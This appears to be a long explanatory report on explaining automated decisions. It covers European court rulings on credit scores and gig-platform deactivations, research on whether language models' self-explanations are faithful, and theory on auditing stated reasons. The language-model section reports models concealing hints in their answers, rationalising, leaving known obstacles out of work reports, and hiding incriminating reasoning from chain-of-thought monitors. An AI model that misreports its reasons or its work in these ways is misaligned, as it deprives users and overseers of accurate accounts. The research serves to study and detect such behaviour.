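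In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), applied this strictly. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019. A poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The data protection authority had ordered the agency to explain the score, and a lower court dismissed the agency's appeal. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment because the lower court had not established that the score led to a decision about this man, and the possibility of one was not enough.

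Germany's Federal Court of Justice also requires a real effect, but has made it easier to prove. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes its ruling of 21 October 2026. A man had received a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over twelve months. The estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in replies to the same bank, and SCHUFA gave no reason for the variation. The court held that someone in his position need only show that the agency sent a company a score and that the company made an adverse decision at around the same time. A court must then presume that the score largely determined the decision, unless the agency casts doubt on this.

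The presumption takes the place of evidence about the bank's actual reason for refusing a loan. A bank that refuses a loan after receiving a poor score may have done so because of the applicant's income. The rule makes the agency responsible for finding out, since it can ask the bank more easily than the applicant can. SCHUFA had also argued that banks must by law assess creditworthiness themselves. The court replied that this duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

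If the presumption holds, SCHUFA's table was not an adequate answer. It listed types of data with ratings from "++" downwards, and the court required SCHUFA to explain how it arrives at the ratings, how it weights them against each other, and why scores differ so sharply. SCHUFA still formally won its appeal, because the judges found the lower court's order to disclose the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" too vague to enforce. They sent the case back for another hearing. According to Pfitzer, the judges also saw no right under the GDPR to learn how scientifically reliable a score is.

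### Did a human decide? Uber's deactivated drivers

Uber told several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the drivers lost significant income and went to court in Amsterdam for information about the decision.

Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that employees in a specialist team made the decisions. Subject to exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects (Metikoš, 2023). A company that can show a human decided therefore has a good argument that neither this ban nor the duty to explain the logic applies.

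A district court accepted Uber's account in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers in person before deciding, and it had given the court too little evidence of what its reviewers did or were qualified to judge. In *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati treats the ruling as guidance on what genuine human involvement must include.

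Uber held the records but had not proved its claim of human review, which remained contested because the court did not find that the reviews had never happened. The records could show whether reviewers' judgment affected the decisions. If reviewers had confirmed all of a thousand flags, at two minutes each, the software would effectively have been making the decisions, whereas rejecting two hundred would mean that their judgment had affected the outcome. The notices to drivers were more clearly at fault, because "fraud" is too vague to refute without knowing which trips Uber considered fraudulent.

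According to WageIndicator, drivers in a related case decided the same day asked how Uber matches them with passengers, sets fares in advance and calculates average ratings. In a third case, also summarised by WageIndicator, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about its "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" and how it allocates journeys. *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), notes that the court recognised a right to meaningful information about the logic of matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing. The companies' answers were incomplete because they had withheld this logic, and no outsider could yet tell whether the answers were also false.

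The companies objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected this as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. The CJEU's later approach is somewhat more favourable to companies because it requires an authority to weigh the trade secret in each case.

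The drivers won their case but did not immediately get their explanation. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied, and ordered it to pay €584,000 to two drivers, one British and one Portuguese, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The €584,000 is equal to 146 days at the daily rate, which a company of Uber's size may have found less costly than providing the explanation.

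### What drivers' own data showed about pay

Drivers can also learn something about a pay system without the company explaining it. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with drivers and union organisers in the United Kingdom to analyse data that drivers had obtained from Uber through access requests. The data covered 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for each trip. After the change, drivers' pay fell and Uber's share of fares rose. Pay became harder to predict and more unequal between drivers, who also spent more time waiting for work.

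These findings about outcomes could contradict a company's claim that its new system had left pay unchanged, but they don't identify the factors that set the price of a particular trip. Comparing two periods also doesn't prove that the algorithm caused the whole difference, since the number of drivers and the demand for rides change too. The drivers had volunteered, so they may not have been typical. Uber supplied the trip records, but drivers can compare the recorded pay with what reached their bank accounts, so a false entry about pay would be much easier to catch than a false account of the pricing logic.

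### A false reason sent to a rider who had died

Foodinho runs the Glovo platform in Italy. On 1 October 2022 one of its riders, Sebastian Galassi, had a fatal road accident in Florence while making a delivery. Glovo then sent him a message saying it had deactivated his account for failing to comply with its terms and conditions. Press reports about the deactivation led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, to open an investigation, which its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) describes.

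Foodinho told the authority that an employee had disabled the account by hand to prevent anyone else from using it. The employee had to choose a reason from a list on the platform that did not include death, so they chose "other", and inspectors found the account still marked that way. The software sends riders a message whenever their status changes, but there was no standard message for a death. Foodinho acknowledged that the deactivation was unrelated to any breach of the terms.

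The stated reason was therefore false by the company's own admission. The internal record did not contain the true reason either, so an auditor who compared the message with the database would have noticed a mismatch but could have learned the cause only from the employees. The episode also shows that a decision made by a human can come with a false automated reason, which a legal test of human involvement would not detect.

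Foodinho deactivated 6,369 Italian accounts in 2022, and its systems recorded 53,861 as blocked. The second figure exceeds the number of couriers active that year (36,545), so it presumably includes repeated blocks. Neither figure measures how many couriers received a wrong reason.

### Inside the excellence score

The inspectors also obtained the factors behind a score and their weights, which most of the insurers had withheld. Glovo gave each rider an "excellence score" based on their last 28 days of using the platform. The weights varied by city, and in Florence they were as follows.

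| Factor | What it measured | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer rating | Feedback from customers | 33% |
| High-demand slots | Time worked in six busy weekend hours | 17% |
| No-show | Booked slots the rider missed | 5% |

The weights alone would mislead a rider, because Glovo rescaled each factor so that the lowest value among the city's riders became 0 and the highest became 5. If the lowest value was 4 and the highest 5, a rider with 4.5 got 2.5. If the weakest riders then improved to 4.4, the same 4.5 would be worth only 0.8. For the customer rating in Florence, that change would lower the rider's weighted total by about half a point, even though their own ratings had not changed. An explanation that listed the four factors correctly but left out the comparison with other riders would omit something a rider needs to know to recover a lost score.

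The software's list of reasons for blocking an account included "Many reassignments" and "Bad rating". Foodinho said that it used neither in Italy and that they appeared because Glovo's Spanish parent supplied the same platform to every country. It later asked the parent to switch them off. Access to the software showed that Foodinho could block accounts for these reasons, but only the history of past blocks could show whether it had.

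### What the riders' app sent

Independent researchers had meanwhile examined the app using network traffic analysis, which typically involves routing a phone's connection through a computer that records what an app sends and where. They found that the app was sending data on riders' movements and activities to third parties the company had not disclosed. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* reports that the authority's investigation confirmed this finding, and suggests that the company had probably not run such an analysis itself until investigators asked about the data breach.

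The researchers could check part of the company's account of who receives riders' data because the app ran on phones that riders controlled. If the app sent a location to an outside server that the company had not listed as a recipient, the account was incomplete. The recordings could not show what happened to the data after it arrived, or how Foodinho's servers ranked riders. Inspectors were better placed to learn that.

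The authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of over 35,000 riders. Until August 2023, the app tracked riders even when they were disconnected and the app was closed, according to the Centro Diritti Umani's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. The authority also ordered the company to display an icon when GPS is active, turn GPS off when the app is in the background, and prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

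The provisions listed in Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* include the GDPR's duties to inform people about the use of their data and to provide safeguards around automated decisions. They do not include Article 15, the right of access, so the fine was not a penalty for a bad answer to an access request. This was Foodinho's second fine. In 2021 the authority had fined it €2.6 million and told it to check that its algorithms for booking shifts and assigning orders did not discriminate (Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021)).

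### Newer rights to an explanation

Under three newer EU laws, it matters less whether software made a decision alone. One of them, the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make any decision to terminate a platform worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that score people's credit or manage workers. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They have this right even if a human reviewed the decision, so Uber's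 defence would not work here. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and regulate these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. Because Article 86 depends on that classification, a delay could leave people unable to rely on it until those rules apply.

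Since 20 November 2026, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has let consumers demand human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated means. The intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a review of the decision. The man who bought by mail order might benefit if he applied to pay in instalments today. CK probably would not, because a monthly phone contract is generally payment for a continuing service, not credit.

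## Language models asked why they answered as they did

Glovo's software sent riders standard messages that people had written in advance. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates its explanations instead. If a user asks why it recommended one job applicant over another, it generates a reason the same way it generates all its text, one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far.

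The explanation is therefore another output. If the model answers "Applicant B" and the user asks why, the model processes the conversation, including its own answer, and writes a reason that fits. It has no log of the earlier calculation to consult. Its training data contained many human explanations for choosing one applicant over another, and the people who rated its answers during later training probably favoured reasons that sounded sensible. They could hardly reward a reason for being true, because they did not know what had driven the answer.

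Within one conversation, the model can draw on the results of its earlier internal calculations as well as on the text, so its explanation could still reflect how it chose its answer. But nothing guarantees that it does, and a person who saw only the question and the answer "Applicant B" could often write an equally convincing reason.

Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer. It is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterward, because the model computes the answer partly from it. If the model multiplies two long numbers step by step, the later steps use the earlier ones. But the model also uses the question directly, so a detail in the question can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Researchers call a self-explanation faithful if it reflects what caused the output.

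Language models are easier to audit than feeds or lenders in one way. A researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing one detail, to deliberately introduce a factor that drives its answers. Andreou and colleagues did something similar when they bought their own Facebook ads.

### Planting a hint

The most common test uses multiple-choice questions. Researchers ask the model each question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to one of the options, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C". They keep the questions where the model switched to the hinted option, because the hint very probably helped cause the switch. They then count how many of the chains of thought for those questions mention the hint.

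Here is an invented example with four options per question.

| Step | Questions |
|---|---|
| Asked with and without a hint | 1,000 |
| Plain answer differed from the hinted option | 800 |
| Of those 800, switched to the hinted option | 240 |
| Of those 240, chain of thought mentions the hint | 60 |

The model mentioned the hint in 60 of 240 cases, or 25%. But models sometimes change their answers for no reason beyond the randomness in how they generate text, so a few of the 240 may have landed on the hinted option by chance. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, correct for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Suppose another 80 of the 800 answers switched to an option that was neither the original nor the hinted one. Each question has two such options, so about 40 answers drifted to each, and about 40 probably drifted to the hinted option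 too. In symbols, with n options, p the share that switched to the hinted option and q the share that switched to some other option, the hint caused this share of the switches:

> α = 1 − q / [(n − 2) × p] = 1 − 0.10 / (2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.83

That leaves 200 switches caused by the hint, and the corrected rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%.

The rate excludes the 200 questions where the model chose the hinted option without a hint, because nobody can tell whether the hint made a difference on those. It also does not reflect how often a model follows hints. A model that switched to the hinted option on only ten questions and never mentioned the hint would score 0%, although it would have hidden the hint's influence on far fewer questions than the model in the table.

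The count also depends on what qualifies as a mention. A chain of thought can mention the hint but misdescribe its effect, for example by quoting the professor and then stating that the opinion was set aside. Studies that treat such cases differently can report different rates for the same texts.

### What the hint tests found

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It compared the thinking text with the answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the result. In 55.4% of these cases, the thinking text mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither mentioned it. The answer mentioned the hint in the remaining 32.8%.

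An auditor who read both the thinking text and the answers would have found the hint mentioned in 88% of cases, while a user who read only the answers would have found it in about a third. This gap matters because many products hide the thinking text or show only a summary. In most cases where the answer didn't mention the hint, the model had already stated the hint's influence in its thinking text and could have repeated it.

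Earlier tests found much lower rates. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which wrote out their reasoning when told to but had no special training in it. Some prompts included a user's guess at the answer, and others began with worked examples in which the correct option was always A. These additions lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned it.

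One of their questions was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. Without the bias, the model reasoned that Rooney is a footballer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, so the sentence is plausible. When A was the right answer in every example and "implausible" was option A, it reasoned that the phrase is uncommon in football and probably refers to American football or golf. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls such explanations rationalisations. Either explanation would look like honest reasoning to someone who had not seen the other.

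Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. One hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, along with the answer. A user would surely want to know if a model had relied on this, but Claude mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

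The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so a shortage of space does not explain the omissions. When the researchers trained a Claude model further in the usual way, on tasks that rewarded correct answers, it mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

In another experiment, the researchers planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded a model for choosing those answers. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test environments it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. It was almost certainly following the hints, because the training had rewarded it for doing so.

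The 2026 figures may reflect progress, since the thinking text in that study acknowledged the hint in at least 55.4% of cases. But the studies used different models and may have differed in their hints and in their criteria for counting a mention. All of them test only whether an explanation includes one factor known to have influenced the answer. They can therefore show that an explanation is incomplete, but not whether the other reasons it gives influenced the answer.

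### Obstacles missing from a report

Models that carry out work for people leave out more practical things than an artificial hint in an exam question. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November with the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The card includes a test called "Blocker Deception". According to its summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models performed much like their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests but were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

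OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle. Suppose a user asks a model to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the November file is missing. The model adds up the other eleven and reports a total. Its description of how it opened the files and summed the columns may be entirely accurate, but the missing file also affected the total, which would have been higher with November's sales. The user will probably assume the total covers the whole year.

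The company also reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. If a few lines of instruction are enough to get the obstacle into the report, the model could have included it all along, and the fault lies in how it chooses what to tell the user. The open-weight models that acknowledged a hint in their thinking text but left it out of the answer seem to have had the same fault.

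The result is a comparison with GPT-6 Astra on two tests. Such tests contain obstacles by design, so a user could not infer how often ordinary reports leave something out, even from an exact failure rate.

### Changing one concept at a time

The hint test works only for influences that researchers think of planting. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) instead examines what is already in the question. It defines faithfulness by comparing the concepts that a model's explanations imply were influential with those that actually were.

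To find the second set, they use another language model to rewrite the question with one concept changed, such as an applicant's gender, while keeping the text realistic. They give both versions to the model under test and compare its answers. Because answers vary between attempts, they use a Bayesian hierarchical model to separate real effects from noise. It estimates the effect of each concept in each question, drawing partly on the results for other questions, so that a few odd answers to one question do not count for too much.

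In this invented example, a model has to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chooses the first applicant 70% of the time in the original version.

| Concept changed | Chooses the first applicant after the change | Explanations that cite the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 45% | 0% |
| Hospital reference | 40% | 85% |
| Years of experience | 68% | 90% |

The explanations are right about the reference, but they omit the effect of gender, which shifts the choice by 25 points, and give great weight to experience, which hardly affects the choice. A hint test could have exposed the first fault but not the second, because it detects only omissions.

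Matton and colleagues found both kinds of fault using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the bias's influence. On medical questions, some made misleading claims about which evidence had affected the model's decision. The medical result is more worrying for anyone who uses the reasons to check the answer. A doctor who reads that a diagnosis rests on a patient's rash may order tests to confirm the rash's cause, even though the model would have given the same diagnosis without the rash.

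Because the method changes one concept at a time, it misses factors that are each enough on their own to produce the answer, as at the stricter lender. An explanation that correctly cites those factors then looks unfaithful. Rewriting a question can also introduce other differences. For example, changing an applicant's gender may make another detail of the story unusual, and the model might be responding to that detail. Any errors the second model makes in the rewriting also affect the measurement.

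### Preferences that the researchers chose

A more exacting test is whether a model can report how much each factor counted in its decisions. The auditor needs to know the weights to check the report, so Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, chose them at random. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on example decisions that followed these hidden weights, then asked the models how heavily they had weighed each attribute.

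Suppose a buyer scores a flat as 80 × daylight + 10 × quiet − 50 × storage, with each attribute rated from 0 to 1.

| | Daylight | Quiet | Storage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Flat 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 29 |

The model learns to choose Flat 2, which most people would consider worse in every respect. A model that explained the choice with common sense would get the reason wrong. To be accurate, it has to report that storage counted heavily against a flat. (The numbers here are invented.)

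The reports were moderately accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review of such experiments, gives correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between the weights the two models reported and those that drove their choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When the same models without the special training guessed the weights, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the reports did not come from general knowledge of what buyers like. The models also could not have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because the researchers asked for the reports in separate conversations.

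A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. That is far better than guessing, but a user who asked about a single attribute in a single decision would often get an answer far from the actual weight. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on examples of accurate reports. This made the models' reports more accurate, including on other complex decisions, some of which the researchers had not trained them to make.

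This is the most encouraging result from these tests because it suggests that developers can train models to explain themselves better. But such training requires correct explanations, which Plunkett and colleagues had because they could determine the weights. A developer who wanted to train a model to explain why it recommended a cancer drug would first have to find out why it did.

Another objection is that the training may have given the models stored knowledge about their own preferences, a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out. The reports would then resemble those of a man who calls himself impatient, perhaps correctly, because his family has always told him so, rather than because he observes his impatience as he speaks.

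The source of a model's report about its reasons matters because an accurate report can become false when the system changes. Suppose a developer retrains the model so that storage no longer counts, but the stored description stays the same. The model will still report an aversion to storage, and a test carried out before the retraining will give false reassurance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore requires more than accuracy for a report to count as introspective. One of its four criteria, grounding, is that the report must depend causally on the internal property it describes, so that changing the property would change the report.

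*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked for evidence of such a link in the models' internal components. It used the same kind of setup, with models that made decisions for fictitious characters according to hidden weights. Sustained training on the decisions alone could make the models' reports accurate. The study then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each internal component contributes to an output, to compare models whose reports were faithful with models whose reports were not. The components that mattered for making decisions and those that mattered for reporting on them were significantly more alike in the faithful models.

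This weakens the objection about stored knowledge, since a model that merely recited a description of itself would depend less on the parts that make the decision. It does not refute the objection, because the model might use the same stored description for both tasks. The method is attractive to auditors because they don't have to interpret the report or know the true reasons. So far, though, it has separated faithful from unfaithful models only in one restricted setting with simple weighted preferences, and whether it could certify a particular explanation from a commercial model is an open question.

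### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can sometimes compare the model's explanation of an answer with the calculation that produced it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku from components that are easier to interpret, because each is active for something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6. They traced which components activated which others as the model produced an answer, then tested their diagram by suppressing components in the original model and observing how the output changed.

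When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

The explanation identifies the right inputs, since changing either number would have changed the answer, and the method it describes does produce 95. But the model did not use that method. This is probably because it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add separately, by getting better at predicting the answers, and neither kind of learning required the model to connect the two skills.

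The difference between the procedure a model describes and the one it used is harmless for a sum. It would matter more under a rule like the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which entitles people to an explanation of the procedure actually applied. A lender that asked a language model to assess an applicant and then explain the assessment might receive a textbook account of credit analysis that names the right inputs but describes a procedure the model didn't use.

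In a second case from the same study, the researchers asked the model to calculate a quantity that involved five times the cosine of a large number, and planted a hint by saying they had got 4 by hand. The model could not calculate the cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The internal trace showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to get 0.8, although its written steps looked like an independent check.

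These traces take a lot of work to produce and are incomplete. The substitute model captures only part of the original's calculation, and the researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are cases where it worked. The addition example therefore shows that a model can describe a procedure it did not use, but provides little evidence of how often this happens. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also several generations old.

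### Can a model observe itself at all?

Some experiments suggest that models have a little access to their own workings, although the addition case might suggest they have none. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added it while a model was processing something unrelated, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, identified the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings, and false alarms were very rare.

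One of Lindsey's tests is especially close to asking a model for its reasons. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer to a question, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model replied that it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both versions, so the reply depended on an internal state as well as on the text. But any reason the model gave for choosing the word was still false, since Lindsey had chosen it.

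Lindsey concludes that current models have a limited, functional form of introspective awareness, but that what looks like introspection is often an illusion. *Can LLMs Introspect?* is more sceptical. In the experiments it examined, a linear probe (a very simple classifier) given only a numerical encoding of the input did as well as the models themselves. A model's correct report about itself may therefore come from clues in the question, without any self-observation. This criticism does not apply to the "bread" test, where the visible text stayed the same.

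Studies comparing models also disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and the models' judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The overview calls the evidence as a whole mixed, which seems fair. A model's ability to report on itself appears to depend on what the question is about, so success on one kind of report is a poor reason to trust another.

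### Is an unmentioned hint a fault?

Some researchers think the hint tests make self-explanations look worse than they are. One argument is that the model may not have needed to mention the hint, because the user wrote the question and can see the professor's opinion in it. A student who changes an answer after hearing a teacher's view, and then finds a good argument for the new answer, might reasonably write down only the argument. A chain of thought is not presented as a list of everything that affected the answer, so it can omit the hint and still be complete.

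This reply is somewhat convincing for hints such as the professor's opinion, but much less so for the unauthorised access hint, which a reader would want to know about. It also fails when the hint points to a wrong answer, because there is no good argument for that answer and the text has to present a bad one as decisive. Nor does it help with the missing file, which the user may be unable to see.

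The other reply is that an unfaithful text can still be informative. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation METR, argue this in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. They note that the hints in the usual test are so easy to follow that a model can use them without reasoning. When they repeated the test with clues that required reasoning to use, the chain of thought almost always showed that reasoning. On this view, a model may well leave out a simple influence, but it cannot easily leave out a long calculation that it needs the text to carry out.

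An explanation that omits a hint can still help an auditor who has something to compare it with. The two arguments about Wayne Rooney look suspicious side by side because they draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. Checking the stated cosine of exactly 0.8 with a calculator also gives reason for suspicion. In both cases the explanation does not state what influenced the answer, but it narrows down where to look.

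How long this will last is less certain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which introduced GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. It said the results showed the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Those findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had pushed the model to avoid detection, so they do not measure how informative its reasoning is in ordinary use.

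## How much an outsider can verify

Researchers who suspect a language model of hiding a reason can rerun the question with one detail changed, but a person refused by a bank usually has only one decision and one stated reason to examine. Computer scientists have worked out some of what such people can establish, alone or by pooling their cases, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### The bouncer problem

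Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare a company that explains its decisions remotely to a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour won't tell them so, because such discrimination is illegal. He will give a reason they are likely to accept, such as their white shoes.

A person affected by a decision can check whether the stated reason is true of them and whether it fits the decision. TikTok's claim about nonexistent comments failed the first check, and an Austrian credit agency's very good score for a refused customer failed the second. A carefully chosen false reason can pass both. The person still can't check the general rule behind the reason, which is that the platform makes the same decision about everyone the reason applies to.

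A company can always pass both checks. It first makes the decision using any facts it likes, including those it wants to hide. It then finds a second rule that uses only acceptable facts and gives the same answer for this one person, and explains that rule instead. An outsider therefore cannot detect the lie from a single explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, proves that for a yes-or-no decision, half of all possible rules based on acceptable facts give the required answer for any one person.

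### Two applicants

Suppose a lender secretly refuses everyone over 60 and admits to using only income and savings.

| | Income | Savings | Age | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $28,000 | $2,000 | 63 | Refused | "Income below $30,000" |
| Ben | $28,000 | $2,000 | 41 | Approved | None |

Suppose a lender sends Ana a notice giving reasonable-looking grounds for its decision. If Ben matches her on every fact the lender admits to using but got a different decision, the lender must have used something else. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair. They prove that at least one such pair is possible whenever a hidden fact affects the decisions. But failing to find one doesn't prove that the lender is honest.

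It matters that Ana and Ben match on savings as well as income. The toy lender refuses only people with both a low income and a missed payment. It could correctly cite only low income when refusing one applicant, then approve another with the same income who had never missed a payment. A lender could therefore often explain why it treated two applicants differently if they match only on the stated reason.

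Le Merrer and Trédan measured how rare incoherent pairs are using public records of 1,000 German bank customers. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict who was a bad credit risk, and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status as facts a bank might want to hide. They gave each of 50 customers the hidden facts of the other 49 in turn. Swapping all four facts changed the prediction in 4.25% of cases on average, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

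The researchers could create any pair they wanted, but Ana has to find Ben. A company can also limit how many queries one person makes, or block people who make too many. The pairs become rarer the less a company relies on the hidden fact.

Honest explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor checking whether a model uses a particular factor, such as age. Suppose the model adds up weighted factors, and the company truthfully reports the nearest profile that would have received the opposite decision. That profile differs from the applicant's on every factor the model uses, and each difference is proportional to the factor's weight. If both profiles have the same age, the model ignores age, so the auditor needs only one query.

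Another type of explanation, called an anchor, gives a range of values within which the decision stays mostly the same. Anchors don't help this auditor at all in the worst case, but typical ones did help in the experiments. These savings depend on the company telling the truth, and Ana wants to find out whether it is.

### Explanations that cover few people

A campaign group could collect and compare the decisions and explanations that many people received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many cases such a comparison would need.

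In their setting, the auditor receives n randomly drawn cases, each with a person's data, the decision and the explanation. An explanation for person x consists of a region Rₓ around that person and a simple rule gₓ that should reproduce the system's decisions f within the region. For example, a lender might state that it refuses applicants aged 30 to 35 who earn $25,000 to $30,000 and have under $1,000 in savings. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

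> L(x) = Pr[ gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in Rₓ ]

The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate what share of explanations have a local loss of at least γ.

To test an explanation, the auditor needs other people who fall within the region it covers. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. If λ is one in a million, a sample of a million people will contain about one person from that region.

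The main theorem turns this into a lower limit on the number of cases. Whatever method the auditor uses, there is some system, with some set of explanations, for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if

> n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants. The auditor allows a margin of error ε₁ on the tolerance and ε₂ on the estimated share, and ε is the larger of the two. The theorem assumes that both margins are below 1/48 and that γ is below 1/3. When ε is small, the limit is close to c₀/(ελ), so regions a tenth of the size require nearly ten times as many cases.

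Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a method that succeeds with roughly 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. An audit is therefore possible when every explanation covers a large enough group.

The region an explanation covers can be extremely small, though. In one artificial example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the system classifies the middle sphere differently from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a linear rule within a ball either has a local loss of at least one sixth or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 24 dimensions, the number of features in the German credit data, that limit is about one person in 94 billion, and only about 8 billion people are alive.

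Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations, but their theorem shows only that every auditing method fails on some system. They accept that anchors may be auditable for data with few features. The theorem also assumes that the auditor can't choose the cases. An auditor who could submit invented applicants could place them inside the region an explanation covers, although these might not resemble real applicants.

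The theorem doesn't cover Shapley values, because they come with neither a region nor a rule. But this also means they make no prediction about other people, so an auditor can't test them against other people's cases.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports the negative result for anchors with nearly exact bounds on the number of cases needed. That number depends largely on how many people one could pick without any of them falling in another's region. The paper also shows that the problem can be unsolvable even for someone who knows the system's rule completely. The share of people in a region who get each decision depends on which people fall in it, so an auditor needs data about the applicants as well as the model.

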